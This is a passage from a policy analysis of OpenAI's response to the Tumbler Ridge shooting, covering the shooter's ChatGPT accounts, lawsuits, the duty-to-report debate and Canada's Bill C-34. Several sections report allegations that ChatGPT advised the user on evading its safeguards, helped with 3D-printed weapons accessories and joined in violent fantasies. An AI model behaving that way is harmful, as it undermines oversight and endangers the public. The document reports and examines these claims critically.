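The most important omissions concern the second account. O'Leary disclosed its existence in February but did not describe its contents. According to Follman, Van Rootselaar had used it to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first account.

If so, the failure was worse than O'Leary's letter implied. It can be hard to recognize a returning user who gives a different name and email address, but it should be much easier when she says that OpenAI has banned her. The company found the account no later than 15 February, eleven days before the letter, so somebody there could have known this by the time O'Leary wrote. O'Leary may not have read the conversations herself, and the company may have thought that describing them would interfere with the police investigation.

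ChatGPT reportedly gave advice on avoiding its safeguards, which is a different kind of failure because it concerns how the product behaved. A looser referral threshold doesn't help if the chatbot is showing users how to avoid detection by the software. O'Leary came closest to addressing this problem when she wrote that OpenAI's models "should respond appropriately" to people "pursuing prohibited behavior", but she didn't tell Solomon in her letter that the model may have done the opposite in this case.

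Follman also reported that Van Rootselaar was still using ChatGPT on the day of the attack. OpenAI had apparently loosened its referral criteria by then, so the second account was very probably active while the new criteria applied.

Either OpenAI's software never flagged the second account, or it did and OpenAI did not call the police. In the first case, the software missed someone whom OpenAI's investigators had already judged dangerous enough to ban. The second case would be more damaging, because reviewers would have had a chance to apply the looser test and either decided against a referral or never looked. O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now report the first account would then be much less reassuring.

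Her letter does not settle which it was. She wrote that OpenAI discovered the second account after the police had named the shooter, but that may be only when the company connected the account to the shooter. The software could have flagged the account's contents earlier without anyone knowing who the user was. Follman asked OpenAI, "Was it flagged? If not, why not?" and had received no answer by 25 September. Solomon could have asked the same thing in February or March without reading any messages, but nothing he has said publicly suggests that he did.

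### Did OpenAI's leaders overrule their staff?

O'Leary also left out any disagreement inside the company, though the ministers already knew from the Wall Street Journal that staff had disagreed. She wrote of the June 2025 review, "We did not identify credible and imminent planning," presenting the outcome as the company's single view. Lawsuits filed since then challenge that portrayal.

British Columbia filed its suit on 21 September in federal court in San Francisco. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP about Van Rootselaar's account and that the company's leaders refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province argues, according to Weichel. It also alleges that Altman was among those who overruled the safety team, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School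 Shooting* (2026), a blog summary of a Guardian report.

The families' lawyers had made a similar allegation in the thirty complaints of 2 September, but they and the province may not have reached this conclusion independently. According to Bot Mutiny, the province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for its claim that leaders overruled the team. Those could be the same people behind the newspaper's original story in February. The province had not seen the chat records either when it sued. Its lawsuit therefore adds a government's backing to the allegation, but perhaps little new evidence.

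If the allegation is true, OpenAI gave Solomon an incomplete account of the decision he had called the company in to explain. He would have had reason to ask who could overrule an investigator, and whether that person still could under the new protocol. If the allegation is false, and the staff had only disagreed among themselves before a manager decided, O'Leary's summary was brief but fair.

Even if the leaders did refuse, the province would have to show that a call would have made a difference. To decide that, a court would need evidence from the RCMP about how it would have treated a warning based on chatbot conversations.

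### How OpenAI has answered the lawsuits

The thirty complaints in September followed a failed private mediation. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby said OpenAI had walked away and called this inexcusable and disgraceful. The company did not immediately respond. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had written on social media that week that it was approaching the litigation "with respect for both the legal process and the families and victims". Neither side has publicly explained what they could not agree on. A settlement might have spared the survivors from testifying, which was Eby's main concern, but it could also have kept OpenAI's internal records out of public view.

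In response to the province, an OpenAI spokesperson told CTV News that the shooting was "an unspeakable tragedy", a phrase O'Leary had used in February, and that the company remained committed to working with governments and police. The quoted parts of the statement do not address whether leaders overruled the review team. Kwon had earlier denied that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, played any part in the decision. His denial addresses one of the families' allegations, but British Columbia's claim would still be true if Altman or anyone else in the leadership had rejected the recommendation.

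In court, OpenAI has so far argued mainly that the cases should be tried in British Columbia. In mid-September it asked the judge to dismiss dozens of the claims on that ground. It said the shooting "implicates British Columbian institutions, law, and public policy", including the police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that many of the witnesses and records were in the province. Sharma replied that the province had sued in California because OpenAI made its decision in the United States.

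Both have a point, because the evidence is in two countries. The records of what OpenAI's reviewers recommended, and who rejected their recommendations, are presumably with the company in California. The evidence on whether a warning would have stopped the attack is mostly in British Columbia. Where the case is heard could affect how much the public learns, because American courts generally let plaintiffs demand a company's internal documents and question its employees under oath before trial. Canadian courts usually allow this on a smaller scale.

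Besides money for the recovery, British Columbia wants a court order directing OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny. Solomon could only request such changes, but if the province wins, OpenAI would have to make them or face penalties.

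## Should AI companies have to report dangerous conversations to police?

A narrow duty to report is easier to defend than a broad one. So few chatbot users are planning violence that even an accurate system will mostly flag people who aren't. If the law punished companies for missing a killer but not for reporting the wrong people, they would report many more users who weren't planning violence. A duty that applied only after a company's own investigators had concluded that a user threatened real people would avoid much of this problem. Even so, it might not have stopped the Tumbler Ridge attack. Police already knew the shooter and had once taken guns from her home, and US prosecutors allege that a friend discussed her plans with her for months without calling the police.

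### The case for a national duty

David Eby wants "a national threshold where all AI companies must report" people who use AI to plan violence, with clear consequences for companies that don't, Global News reported. PIPEDA, the privacy law, allows companies to report some of these users to the police but doesn't require them to.

Companies have more incentive to stay silent than to report. A company that reports a user risks a privacy complaint and may lose customers who expected their conversations to stay private. A company that says nothing usually faces no consequences, because few flagged users go on to kill anyone and the public rarely hears about unreported cases. OpenAI's decision not to report became public because people familiar with it spoke to a newspaper. A penalty would give companies a reason to worry about the cases they don't report. A common threshold for reporting would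 also protect companies that report readily from losing customers to those that don't.

Supporters of a duty to report can also answer part of the privacy objection, since companies already scan conversations and sometimes read them. *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026) quotes Taylor Owen, the McGill researcher on the government's expert panel, as saying this is "already happening, in the absence of regulation". Owen added that the public does not know who uses the information or on what terms. The article also cites a survey for the federal privacy commissioner in which 40% of Canadians said businesses respect their privacy rights and 62% said the government does. The survey covered privacy in general, and people may feel differently about police reading their chats, but it gives little reason to think Canadians would rather leave the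 decision to report to OpenAI.

Sean Fraser, the justice minister, focused instead on how companies assess threats. He thought they could prevent tragedies by properly judging whether a threat is credible and imminent. A duty to report alone would not make companies better at this, but a law could also require trained assessors and a written reason whenever a company decides not to refer a case to police.

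It could also settle whose conclusion triggers the duty, which may be the most important detail. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat in June 2025. If so, a duty triggered by that finding would have required OpenAI to report the case to the police. OpenAI says its reviewers found no credible and imminent planning, in which case the same duty would not have required a report.

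Some people blame Canadian law as much as the company. The health ethicist Bélisle-Pipon (2026) took that view in *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada's AI Regulation Failure* in the week of the Ottawa meeting. In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she had asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Criminal penalties would be a much stronger incentive than a fine and would make it more important to define exactly what a company must do.

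### What Geist would require instead

Michael Geist, the law professor who wants companies to publish their reporting standards and yearly totals, points out that most debate about regulating AI content has been about what chatbots say. One example is the US congressional hearings on suicide and self-harm that followed the death of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user. He thinks requiring companies to monitor and report what users say is very different. If the standard for reporting is too low, he says, people could face police investigations "or worse" over things they wrote in private.

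He also doubts that the duty would stay limited to chatbots. Technology companies also handle text messages, emails and stored documents, so the same standard would presumably come to cover almost everything people write.

Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's former privacy commissioner, made a related argument to Osman, saying that once governments can demand personal information, they will always find a reason why they need it. Fraser had given her some grounds for concern in February, when he spoke of understanding the conversations that police are "currently blind to". Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, warned in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that policies written after a horrific crime may fail to prevent the next one and may create new harms. Sharon Polsky, who heads the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked how far private companies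 "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

In February, Geist said OpenAI's approach sounded "quite reasonable" from what he had heard, and he wanted people to judge the company on its processes and whether it had followed them. No one had yet alleged in court that executives overruled the investigators. That allegation would count heavily against OpenAI by Geist's test if the plaintiffs prove it.

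A company could publish a poor threshold and follow it faithfully. To allow for this, Geist wants the government to develop uniform requirements if companies' standards turn out to be too strict. He and Eby could therefore both end up supporting a national standard, though Geist would want to see the companies' existing rules first and would set a higher threshold for reporting. Bill C-34, the government's eventual response, is closer to Geist's proposal because it would make companies describe their practice on notifying police.

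Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner has suggested another safeguard. According to Osman, her online harms bill would cover AI platforms but would have a judge, rather than a government body, decide whether anyone may access personal information. This is a good check on police who want to see a user's conversations, but it does not solve the problem of June 2025, when only OpenAI knew there was anything to ask a judge about. A law could combine the two ideas by requiring companies to send police a short warning and requiring police to get a judge's permission before reading the full conversations.

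### Is a chatbot like email?

Geist told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google "actively monitor emails and report on them", and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. The comparison works well for privacy, because people ask chatbots about their health, relationships and money, and many think of the exchange as something like a diary. A person who would object to a company reading their letters for signs of danger has much the same reason to object to it reading their chatbot conversations.

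Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator, rejected the comparison. She replied on social media that chatbots are "designed to be agreeable and persuasive", which she called potentially deadly in the wrong hands, BetaKit reported. Unlike an email provider, which carries messages between people, a chatbot writes half the conversation, and the company that built it is responsible for how it answers.

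Later reporting has strengthened her argument. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a November media report alleging that ChatGPT advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories in the months before the attack. It allegedly also joined in graphic violent fantasies. An email service could not have done either. The FBI says the shooter told a friend that she had a 3D-printed part for a gun, but no public evidence shows that ChatGPT helped her make it.

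Mac's point supports controlling what chatbots say more than it supports reporting their users, and Geist treats those as separate questions. But it also bears on reporting, because a company whose product has helped someone prepare for violence has more responsibility to warn others than a company that merely delivered a message. An agreeable chatbot also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If it plays along with a violent fantasy and adds to it, the conversation may look more like a plan than anything the user would have written alone.

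### How many referrals would be wrong?

A looser reporting threshold would alert police to more dangerous people but also send them more conversations from harmless people. Emily Laidlaw, the Calgary law professor, supports including chatbots in online safety law but told Osman that the government would have to "very narrowly set down what that threshold would be".

An example with invented numbers shows why most flagged users are likely to be harmless. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and 10 of them are planning violence. The company's software catches 9 of the 10, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged users is planning violence.

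Human reviewers then read the flagged accounts. Suppose they refer 8 of the 9 planners and only 1% of the others, or about 100 people. The police receive about 108 referrals, and more than nine in ten are mistakes, even though the software and the reviewers both performed well. Two planners also go unreported, because the software missed one and the reviewers missed the other.

The table, which is also invented, keeps the same software and changes only how readily the reviewers refer an account.

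| Reviewers' threshold | Planners referred, out of 10 | Planners missed | Other people referred | Share of referrals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: refer 5 of the 9 flagged planners and 0.1% of the others | 5 | 5 | about 10 | 33% |
| Middle: refer 8 of the 9 and 1% of the others | 8 | 2 | about 100 | 7% |
| Loose: refer all 9 and 5% of the others | 9 | 1 | about 500 | 2% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one catches one more planner but also leads to police reports on another 400 people who are planning nothing. O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had stopped expecting users to mention a target, means and timing. That change loosened the company's threshold, but nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much.

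Even the loose threshold misses the tenth planner, because reviewers see only the accounts that the software flags. The company could make the software more sensitive, but if it then flagged 1% of harmless users instead of 0.1%, reviewers would have 100,000 accounts to read.

The real numbers may be quite different from the example's. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals worldwide from July to September, or a little over two a day. At the example's middle threshold, a service with 300 million users would make more than 3,000 referrals, or about 800 a quarter if the example covers a year. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it is probably more selective than the invented company. It has not published the figures needed to judge the drawbacks of this selectiveness, such as how many accounts its staff review and how many referrals turn out to be justified.

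The harm done by a mistaken referral depends on how police respond. If an officer who knows the family makes a phone call, many people would accept 400 mistaken referrals to stop one attack. Sending armed officers to the door of someone in a mental health crisis would be much harder to justify. Zajko told BetaKit that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of the worrying material that passes through ChatGPT, including messages from people with mental health problems. Some of those people might stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought their conversations could be reported to police, and the company would lose its chance to direct them to help.

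But police have records that a company cannot see. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they check the 108 people and find earlier violent incidents or seized guns for 4 of the 8 planners and 2 of the 100 others. They could then start with six people, four of them planners. This is the best argument for Eby's view that companies should hand over what they know and let the police decide. The drawback is that police would also hold information about 100 people who weren't planning anything.

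Penalties would affect these numbers too. If a company is fined only when it fails to report someone who later attacks, its safest policy is to report almost everyone its software flags. A better law would penalize a company for failing to follow a proper process, such as ignoring its own investigators or keeping no record of its reasons, but would not punish a careful reviewer for a mistake that became obvious only later. This fits Geist's view that people should judge the process, and it would still give Eby meaningful consequences for companies.

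### What police already knew about the shooter

A check of police records might have helped in Van Rootselaar's case. Officers had gone to her home several times on mental health calls, and she had been hospitalized more than once under the province's Mental Health Act. The last police visit, in the spring of 2025, was about her mental health, including self-harm. OpenAI banned her account that June, so a referral then would have reached a detachment that had dealt with her weeks or months earlier.

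Police had also seized guns from the home under the Criminal Code during a visit in the two years before the attack. The lawful owner successfully applied to get them back, and a relative said they were returned about a month before the shooting.

Whether she used any of those guns is disputed. On 13 February, RCMP Deputy Commissioner Dwayne McDonald said police had never seized the main gun from the school or the shotgun from the home. The headline of The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) suggests otherwise for at least one rifle. Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun* (2026) describes a November filing that alleges the RCMP gave back a gun she later used in the attack.

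RCMP Commissioner Mike Duheme wrote in September that details of the guns would stay secret because the investigation was still active, according to *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* (Bronskill, 2026).

If the relative is right about the date, police decided to return the guns several months after OpenAI banned the account. A referral from June 2025 would have been in their files, and it could have given them a reason to refuse, or to ask a court to refuse. But if none of the returned guns was used in the shooting, keeping them might not have been enough to prevent it. The case would also be weaker evidence about the decision to return them.

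### What US prosecutors allege

In October, prosecutors in Seattle charged James Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, with conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country. Bryant, who goes by Melody and uses female pronouns, has pleaded not guilty, and her trial starts on 21 December (Brenna Owen, *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect James Bryant pleads not guilty in U.S. court*, 2026). A grand jury has indicted her, which means it found probable cause for the case to proceed (The Canadian Press, *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant*, 2026). Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof of guilt.

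The Canadian Press' *New details in extensive FBI account* (2026) sets out the allegations. Bryant and Van Rootselaar met online about three years ago and lost touch while Van Rootselaar was in an institution after setting fire to her room. In the six months before the attack, they spoke every day on Discord, a messaging platform. Bryant allegedly gave advice and helped set up a livestream. In the last few days, Bryant told Van Rootselaar that she did not have to go through with it, but kept helping and did not alert the police.

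Prosecutors say the pair prepared for this attack in messages from November 2025 onward, but the complaint also quotes messages from August about possible targets. Around then, Van Rootselaar allegedly told Bryant that she had stolen guns and ammunition from the family's gun safe and was hiding them in her room for a mass shooting. The attack was still far off when OpenAI banned her in June, but if the allegations are true, she was choosing targets and arming herself within about two months of the ban, sooner than the November date suggests.

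The theft is hard to reconcile with police returning the guns only in January. The safe may have held other guns, or police may have returned some earlier than the relative remembered.

The allegations also show that a duty confined to AI companies could miss planning that happens elsewhere. The clearest planning described in the complaint took place between two people on Discord, while Eby's proposal covers AI companies. Parliament could extend the duty to messaging services, but companies would then have to report on private correspondence, as Geist warned. Neither version would have applied to Bryant, who is charged with helping with the attack, not with failing to report it.

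### Would a referral in June 2025 have prevented the attack?

After OpenAI met provincial representatives in February, Eby said he thought the victims would not have been shot if the company had reported its suspicions, according to Island Social Trends, a local news site. In its lawsuit, British Columbia makes the more cautious claim that a call "could have" prevented the tragedy.

The evidence better supports the cautious claim that a warning in June might have helped. It would have had to reach the right detachment, and officers would have had to connect it with their earlier visits and do something that still made a difference eight months later. They might have checked how the family stored its guns before Van Rootselaar allegedly took them in August, or arranged for a doctor to assess her. They might also have spoken to her, found no plan and closed the file. The attention she was already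 receiving from police and hospitals did not prevent the shooting.

Her intentions may have been less settled than the long preparation suggests. Prosecutors allege that on the day before the attack she told Bryant she did not want to go ahead unless she knew someone would livestream it. The Canadian Press' *FBI describes arrest of Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect* (2026) reports that Bryant's willingness to do so may have encouraged her. If she was still hesitating then, someone who intervened months earlier might have changed her mind. But this depends on allegations that no court has tested, and a person who hesitates can still go through with an attack.

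Another British Columbia case shows that a warning can lead to a charge, but that this can take months. According to Sooke RCMP's *Alleged threats of school shooting* (2026), police in Louisville, Kentucky, learned on 19 July 2025 of school shooting threats that a local 15-year-old had allegedly made on Discord. They found that the teenager was regularly in touch with someone in Canada, whom investigators later traced to the Sooke area. The RCMP announced a charge against the Canadian youth on 30 March 2026, more than eight months after the first warning and slightly longer than the time between OpenAI's ban and the Tumbler Ridge attack. But police can act to protect a school well before they lay a charge, and OpenAI could have given them an identified account instead of an unknown contact.

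OpenAI also had a chance to alert the police after June. The November report that Joveski describes concerns ChatGPT conversations from the months before the attack, when Van Rootselaar was allegedly collecting weapons and discussing targets with Bryant. A referral based on those conversations would have given the police more specific evidence and more reason to search her room, much closer to the attack. But OpenAI would first have had to notice that a user it had banned had returned.

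## Did the government carry out its threat to legislate?

The government has carried out only part of its threat, and none of it is law yet. On 10 June 2026, fifteen weeks after Fraser's warning, it introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would regulate large AI chatbots as well as social media. A chatbot would have to break off a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The company would have to tell a new regulator how it decides whether to call the police, but it would not be required to call them. In early December the bill was still before a House of Commons committee.

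### From the warning to the bill

On the day OpenAI came to Ottawa, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes sent Solomon and Miller a memo, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), urging them to revive the core of the online harms bill that had died in 2025 and extend it to chatbots. They thought Solomon was right to call OpenAI in but should not have needed to. They argued that with a regulator in place, the government would already have known when companies go to the police, "because they would be required to tell us".

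In the memo, Owen and Hayes also warned against focusing on mandatory reports to police. They argued that a duty to report helps only once harm is imminent, and that disclosing private conversations on that scale "sits uneasily" with the Charter, Canada's constitutional bill of rights. They preferred duties that apply earlier, such as assessing risks and publishing plans to reduce them. They also told the ministers not to delay chatbot rules for the AI strategy or the privacy bill, both Solomon's responsibility.

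The government eventually took most of this advice, but it was slower to commit than Fraser's warning suggested. The day after he spoke, the Heritage Department wrote to its expert panel about "emerging risks surrounding AI". Miller's press secretary said the same day that the government had not decided whether to legislate on chatbots (Patriquin, 2026, *Feds reconvene Trudeau-era online harms panel amid chatbot fears*). The panel had last met in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, and the bill that followed had no chatbot provisions.

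Miller first met the panel on 11 March (Government of Canada, 2026). In mid-April he was still leaving it to the experts to advise whether the bill should cover chatbots. *Online harms bill should cover AI chatbots* (rdnewsNOW, 2026) reports that panel member Emily Laidlaw could not see how the government could bring back an online harms bill without addressing a technology "facilitating some of the most harm to vulnerable adults and children". Owen, also on the panel, agreed, as did Lianna McDonald of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

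Vivek Krishnamurthy, a law professor on the panel, was more cautious. He pointed out that chatbots can cause different harms from social media, such as emotional dependence, and that companies are building the same abilities into ordinary software. He said a law aimed at chatbots might not apply if the AI features in Microsoft Word "start misbehaving". The panel finished its work in May. The government had not published summaries of the sessions when it introduced the bill, so it is hard to tell how much the panel influenced the provisions on police.

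Miller introduced the bill, and Solomon's part in the announcement was a supporting quotation about the need for "clear rules". The news release from the Government of Canada (2026) did not name OpenAI or Tumbler Ridge. Both the release and the news coverage focused on children, because the bill would also bar people under 16 from having accounts on some social media services. CP24's *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026) is typical of the coverage.

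### Which chatbots would the bill cover?

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service as an AI system that the public in Canada can reach online, that converses in a human-like way, and whose answers its developer has not fully determined in advance. The system must also be "capable of being used" to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapy.

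The word "capable" makes this definition very broad. In *Everything All At Once*, a review published the day the bill appeared, law professor Geist concluded that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all meet the test, although their makers sell them as general assistants. He considered this a flaw, particularly because the bill exempts only systems that exclusively serve purposes the cabinet has yet to specify. But a definition limited to products designed as companions could have left out ChatGPT, the chatbot that prompted the ministers' warning.

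The duties would apply only to services with enough users, and the cabinet would set that number later by regulation. The cabinet could also add a smaller chatbot that posed a significant risk of harm. No chatbot is covered until the cabinet acts, and even then a user banned from ChatGPT could move to a service too small to be covered.

The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* explains that the bill excludes private messaging to protect privacy. The exclusion does not extend to chatbots, even though many people regard conversations with them as private too. Van Rootselaar's exchanges with ChatGPT could therefore fall under the new rules, while her alleged planning with James Bryant in private messages on Discord would not.

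### What would a chatbot company have to do?

Section 51 contains the duty most obviously connected to Tumbler Ridge. It applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or says they intend to hurt themselves or do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must "immediately interrupt" the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service. The service must be available at that moment and let the user interact with a human being, so a link to a page of advice would not be enough.

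A company would also need adequate measures against the risk that its chatbot will produce harmful content or behave harmfully. The bill limits harmful content to seven categories, including content that incites violence. Harmful behaviour includes posing as a doctor, manipulating a user into emotional attachment, and encouraging someone to kill. According to Geist, these duties resemble laws in California and New York, which should make them easier for American companies to accept. The bill sets no minimum age for having a chatbot account.

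The bill does not require a company to search its service proactively for harmful content. In practice, though, section 51 would require automated, though not human, monitoring of conversations, because a chatbot cannot interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill unless software recognizes what the user has written.

Each company would also have to submit a digital safety plan to the regulator and publish a version of it. The plan would describe the risks the company has found, its safeguards and how well they work. It would also explain how the company deals with content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The table shows how much of this information the regulator and the public would each get.

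| Information about notifying police | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|
| The company's criteria and procedures, "if any" | Yes | Yes, except for trade secrets and confidential business or technical information |
| Number of notifications | Yes | Yes, unless it could prejudice an investigation |
| Names of the police forces notified | Yes | Yes, unless it could prejudice an investigation |
| Circumstances of the notifications | Yes | No |
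| Number of cases considered but not reported | Not required | Not required |

This would clearly improve on the single worldwide total that OpenAI has published so far. But the exception for confidential information is a weakness, because OpenAI could argue that its unpublished "structured criteria" are confidential technical information.

The words "if any" also mean that a company could comply by reporting that it has no criteria for calling the police, though publishing that would be embarrassing.

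### Would anyone have to call the police?

The bill would require the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP, what information to provide and how to send it, but it would not require companies to call the police. The Commission would have to consult the RCMP and the privacy commissioner before issuing the guidelines. A company could face penalties for breaking the Act, the regulations or an order, but not for ignoring the guidelines, so OpenAI could still choose not to notify the police.

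The guidelines would give Canada something close to the national threshold David Eby wanted, but without the consequences he wanted for ignoring it. They would also start from a much lower standard than OpenAI's. The bill refers to "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious injury, and does not require the violence to be imminent or the user to have planned anything.

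That low standard could conflict with PIPEDA, the privacy law, whose exception for suspected offences requires reasonable grounds to *believe*. Canadian courts treat suspicion as a lower standard than belief, so a company following the new guidelines might report a user whom PIPEDA does not clearly allow it to report. Because the guidelines are voluntary, the company could not easily argue that the disclosure was "required by law". The Commission could avoid this conflict by writing narrower guidelines, or Parliament could amend PIPEDA.

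It is unclear whether the update to PIPEDA that Solomon promised in February will cover reports to police. His national AI strategy is less relevant to the February warning, since a strategy cannot bind companies. The government included chatbots in Miller's bill so that it could regulate them without waiting for the PIPEDA update or the strategy.

The government also left open the possibility of making notification compulsory. The minister responsible would have to begin a review of the law within three years of the review provision taking effect, and every five years after that. After consulting the RCMP, the minister would have to assess whether companies' own measures are getting dangerous content reported, and recommend whether to make notification compulsory. The minister would have up to a year after the review to table the report. If the provision took effect in 2027, the recommendation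 might not reach Parliament until 2031 or later, and MPs would then have to pass another law to create the duty.

### What powers would the regulator have?

When checking whether a company was complying, the Commission could issue a real summons, with the same powers as a superior court to order people to appear, question them under oath and demand documents. Enforcing such an order against someone in San Francisco could still be difficult. But the Commission could penalize the company for obstructing it, which neither Solomon nor a parliamentary committee could do in February.

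A company that broke the Act could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Each day that a violation continued would count as a separate violation. Defying an order or misleading the Commission would be a more serious offence, with a maximum fine of $20 million or 5% of revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million and 5% would be $1 billion. A company that could show it had taken proper care would have a defence.

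Geist noted that these maximums are lower than the 6% and 8% of revenue in Bill C-63, the previous online harms bill. He suggested that the government may have been trying to avoid a trade dispute with the United States, which is plausible because American officials had already complained about this kind of regulation. Even the reduced penalties are far more than OpenAI risked by disappointing Solomon.

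The bill would also let employees who think their company is handling danger badly complain to the Commission and ask it to keep their identity secret. This might not have helped the OpenAI staff who wanted to call the police in June 2025, because only "a person in Canada" could make such a complaint, which apparently excludes employees in California.

### How would the bill have changed June 2025?

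Even if the bill had been fully in force when Van Rootselaar described gun violence to ChatGPT, and the cabinet had set a user threshold low enough to cover ChatGPT, the duty to interrupt her would have depended on what she wrote. Section 51 applies only if the user expresses an intention, and a person can describe violent scenarios for days without expressing one. The duty probably would have applied if she threatened real people, as the plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigators concluded, but it may not have if the conversations read like fiction.

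An interruption might have put her in touch with someone who could help. She could also have ignored the offer and carried on, since the bill does not require the company to end the conversation permanently or close the account. OpenAI's own plan to let ChatGPT end conversations with users who fixate on violence may be broader in one respect, because it could apply to people who never express an intention to act.

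The bill would probably have made more difference to the second account. It does not require companies to detect banned users who return. But its duty to interrupt applies to every conversation, so ChatGPT would have had to respond to an expressed intention to kill even if OpenAI did not know it had banned the user before. O'Leary's promise to catch returning users, by contrast, helps only when the detection works.

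A less obvious gap is that the bill's rules on what a chatbot may say might not cover ChatGPT's alleged advice to the shooter about 3D-printed weapons accessories. Under the bill, content "incites violence" only if it actively encourages or threatens violence, and practical instructions may do neither. Another category covers providing skills for terrorism or violent extremism, but only where the violence has a political, religious or ideological purpose. Technical help for a school shooter with no such purpose could fall outside both categories. The Commission could close the gap by adding to the list of harmful behaviour.

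The guidelines would probably have favoured calling the police. If investigators thought she posed a credible threat, they had reasonable grounds to suspect a risk, even if no attack seemed imminent. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to refer her to the police could have cited a Canadian standard written with the RCMP's advice. An executive would still have been free to refuse, but only by knowingly departing from that standard, which the families' lawyers could later have used in court.

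OpenAI's digital safety plan would not have revealed the decision not to notify police either. It would have included the company's criteria for notifying police and the number of times it did so, but not the cases it decided not to report. This is the bill's most serious omission for a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the controversy is about such a decision. The Commission could largely fix it without creating a duty to report, because it can require additional information in the plans. It could ask how many cases reached human review, how many the reviewers recommended reporting, and how often someone more senior overruled them.

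After the shooting, Solomon would not have had to ask OpenAI what its threshold was, because the Commission would already have had it on file. The Commission could also have investigated whether ChatGPT interrupted the shooter when it should have, which would probably have meant reading the conversations. But it could not have penalized OpenAI simply for failing to call the police.

### How have people responded?

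Geist approved of the decision not to require reports to police. He had argued for transparency about companies' policies instead, and he called section 51 "the direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge". That fairly describes the government's choice to change what the chatbot does and let the company decide whether to report to police. His main worry was how much the government had left for later. By December he had counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to regulations and the regulator, 19 for the cabinet and 31 for the Commission (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*).

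British Columbia evidently did not think C-34 was tough enough. Three months after the bill became public, Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, asked for a change to the Criminal Code, which the bill does not amend. Geist thinks criminal and human rights provisions held up the previous online harms bill for months, which may help explain why C-34 contains no Criminal Code changes.

Opposition MPs have focused on the regulator. Conservative MP Rachael Thomas said there were "big questions" about the scope of its authority, and her party and the Bloc Québécois both called for more transparency about it, according to *MPs eager to move forward on C-34* (Collins, 2026). Their concern also applies to the police guidelines, because MPs are being asked to approve the bill without knowing when the Commission will tell companies to report someone to the police.

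Covering chatbots has been less contentious. According to Geist's *The Wrong Ban* (2026), the Commons heritage committee recommended this in a June report on social media and children, and the government endorsed many of the report's recommendations in October.

### Where does the bill stand in December 2026?

The House debated the bill in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). When Miller appeared on 1 December, he cited Tumbler Ridge as an example of the real consequences of online harm and said he was open to amendments. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) on the Canadian media policy blog MediaPolicy.ca.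 The Liberals have a majority, so Miller can largely decide which changes pass.

None of the amendments that have attracted attention concerns police notification. Most of the argument is about the age limit and the identity checks it would require of adults. Conservatives also want a narrower definition of hateful content. Laidlaw asked the committee to delay the age limit until the Commission can assess companies' safety plans, and to require those plans to address addictive design and recommendation systems. Miller has expressed interest in extending the bill to large gaming platforms such as Roblox.

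Witnesses have had similar priorities. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, told the committee that the bill had three big flaws, which concerned the Commission's independence, the protection of rights in safety plans, and age checks (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). Geist's opening statement on 1 December covered the age limit, the undecided regulations and online hate. In June he had warned that putting so much into one bill would invite opposition from every direction. So far, the chatbot rules have been neglected more than opposed. MPs could approve the government's main response to Tumbler Ridge with little debate about whether it would have led anyone to call the police.

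The rules would not take effect as soon as the bill passed, because the cabinet would choose the starting dates and the Commission does not exist yet. According to Geist, Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that the government estimated it would take 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the regulator and for the regulator to issue regulations or guidance. If Parliament passed the bill in spring 2027, companies might not have the police guidelines until 2028, about three years after OpenAI banned the account.
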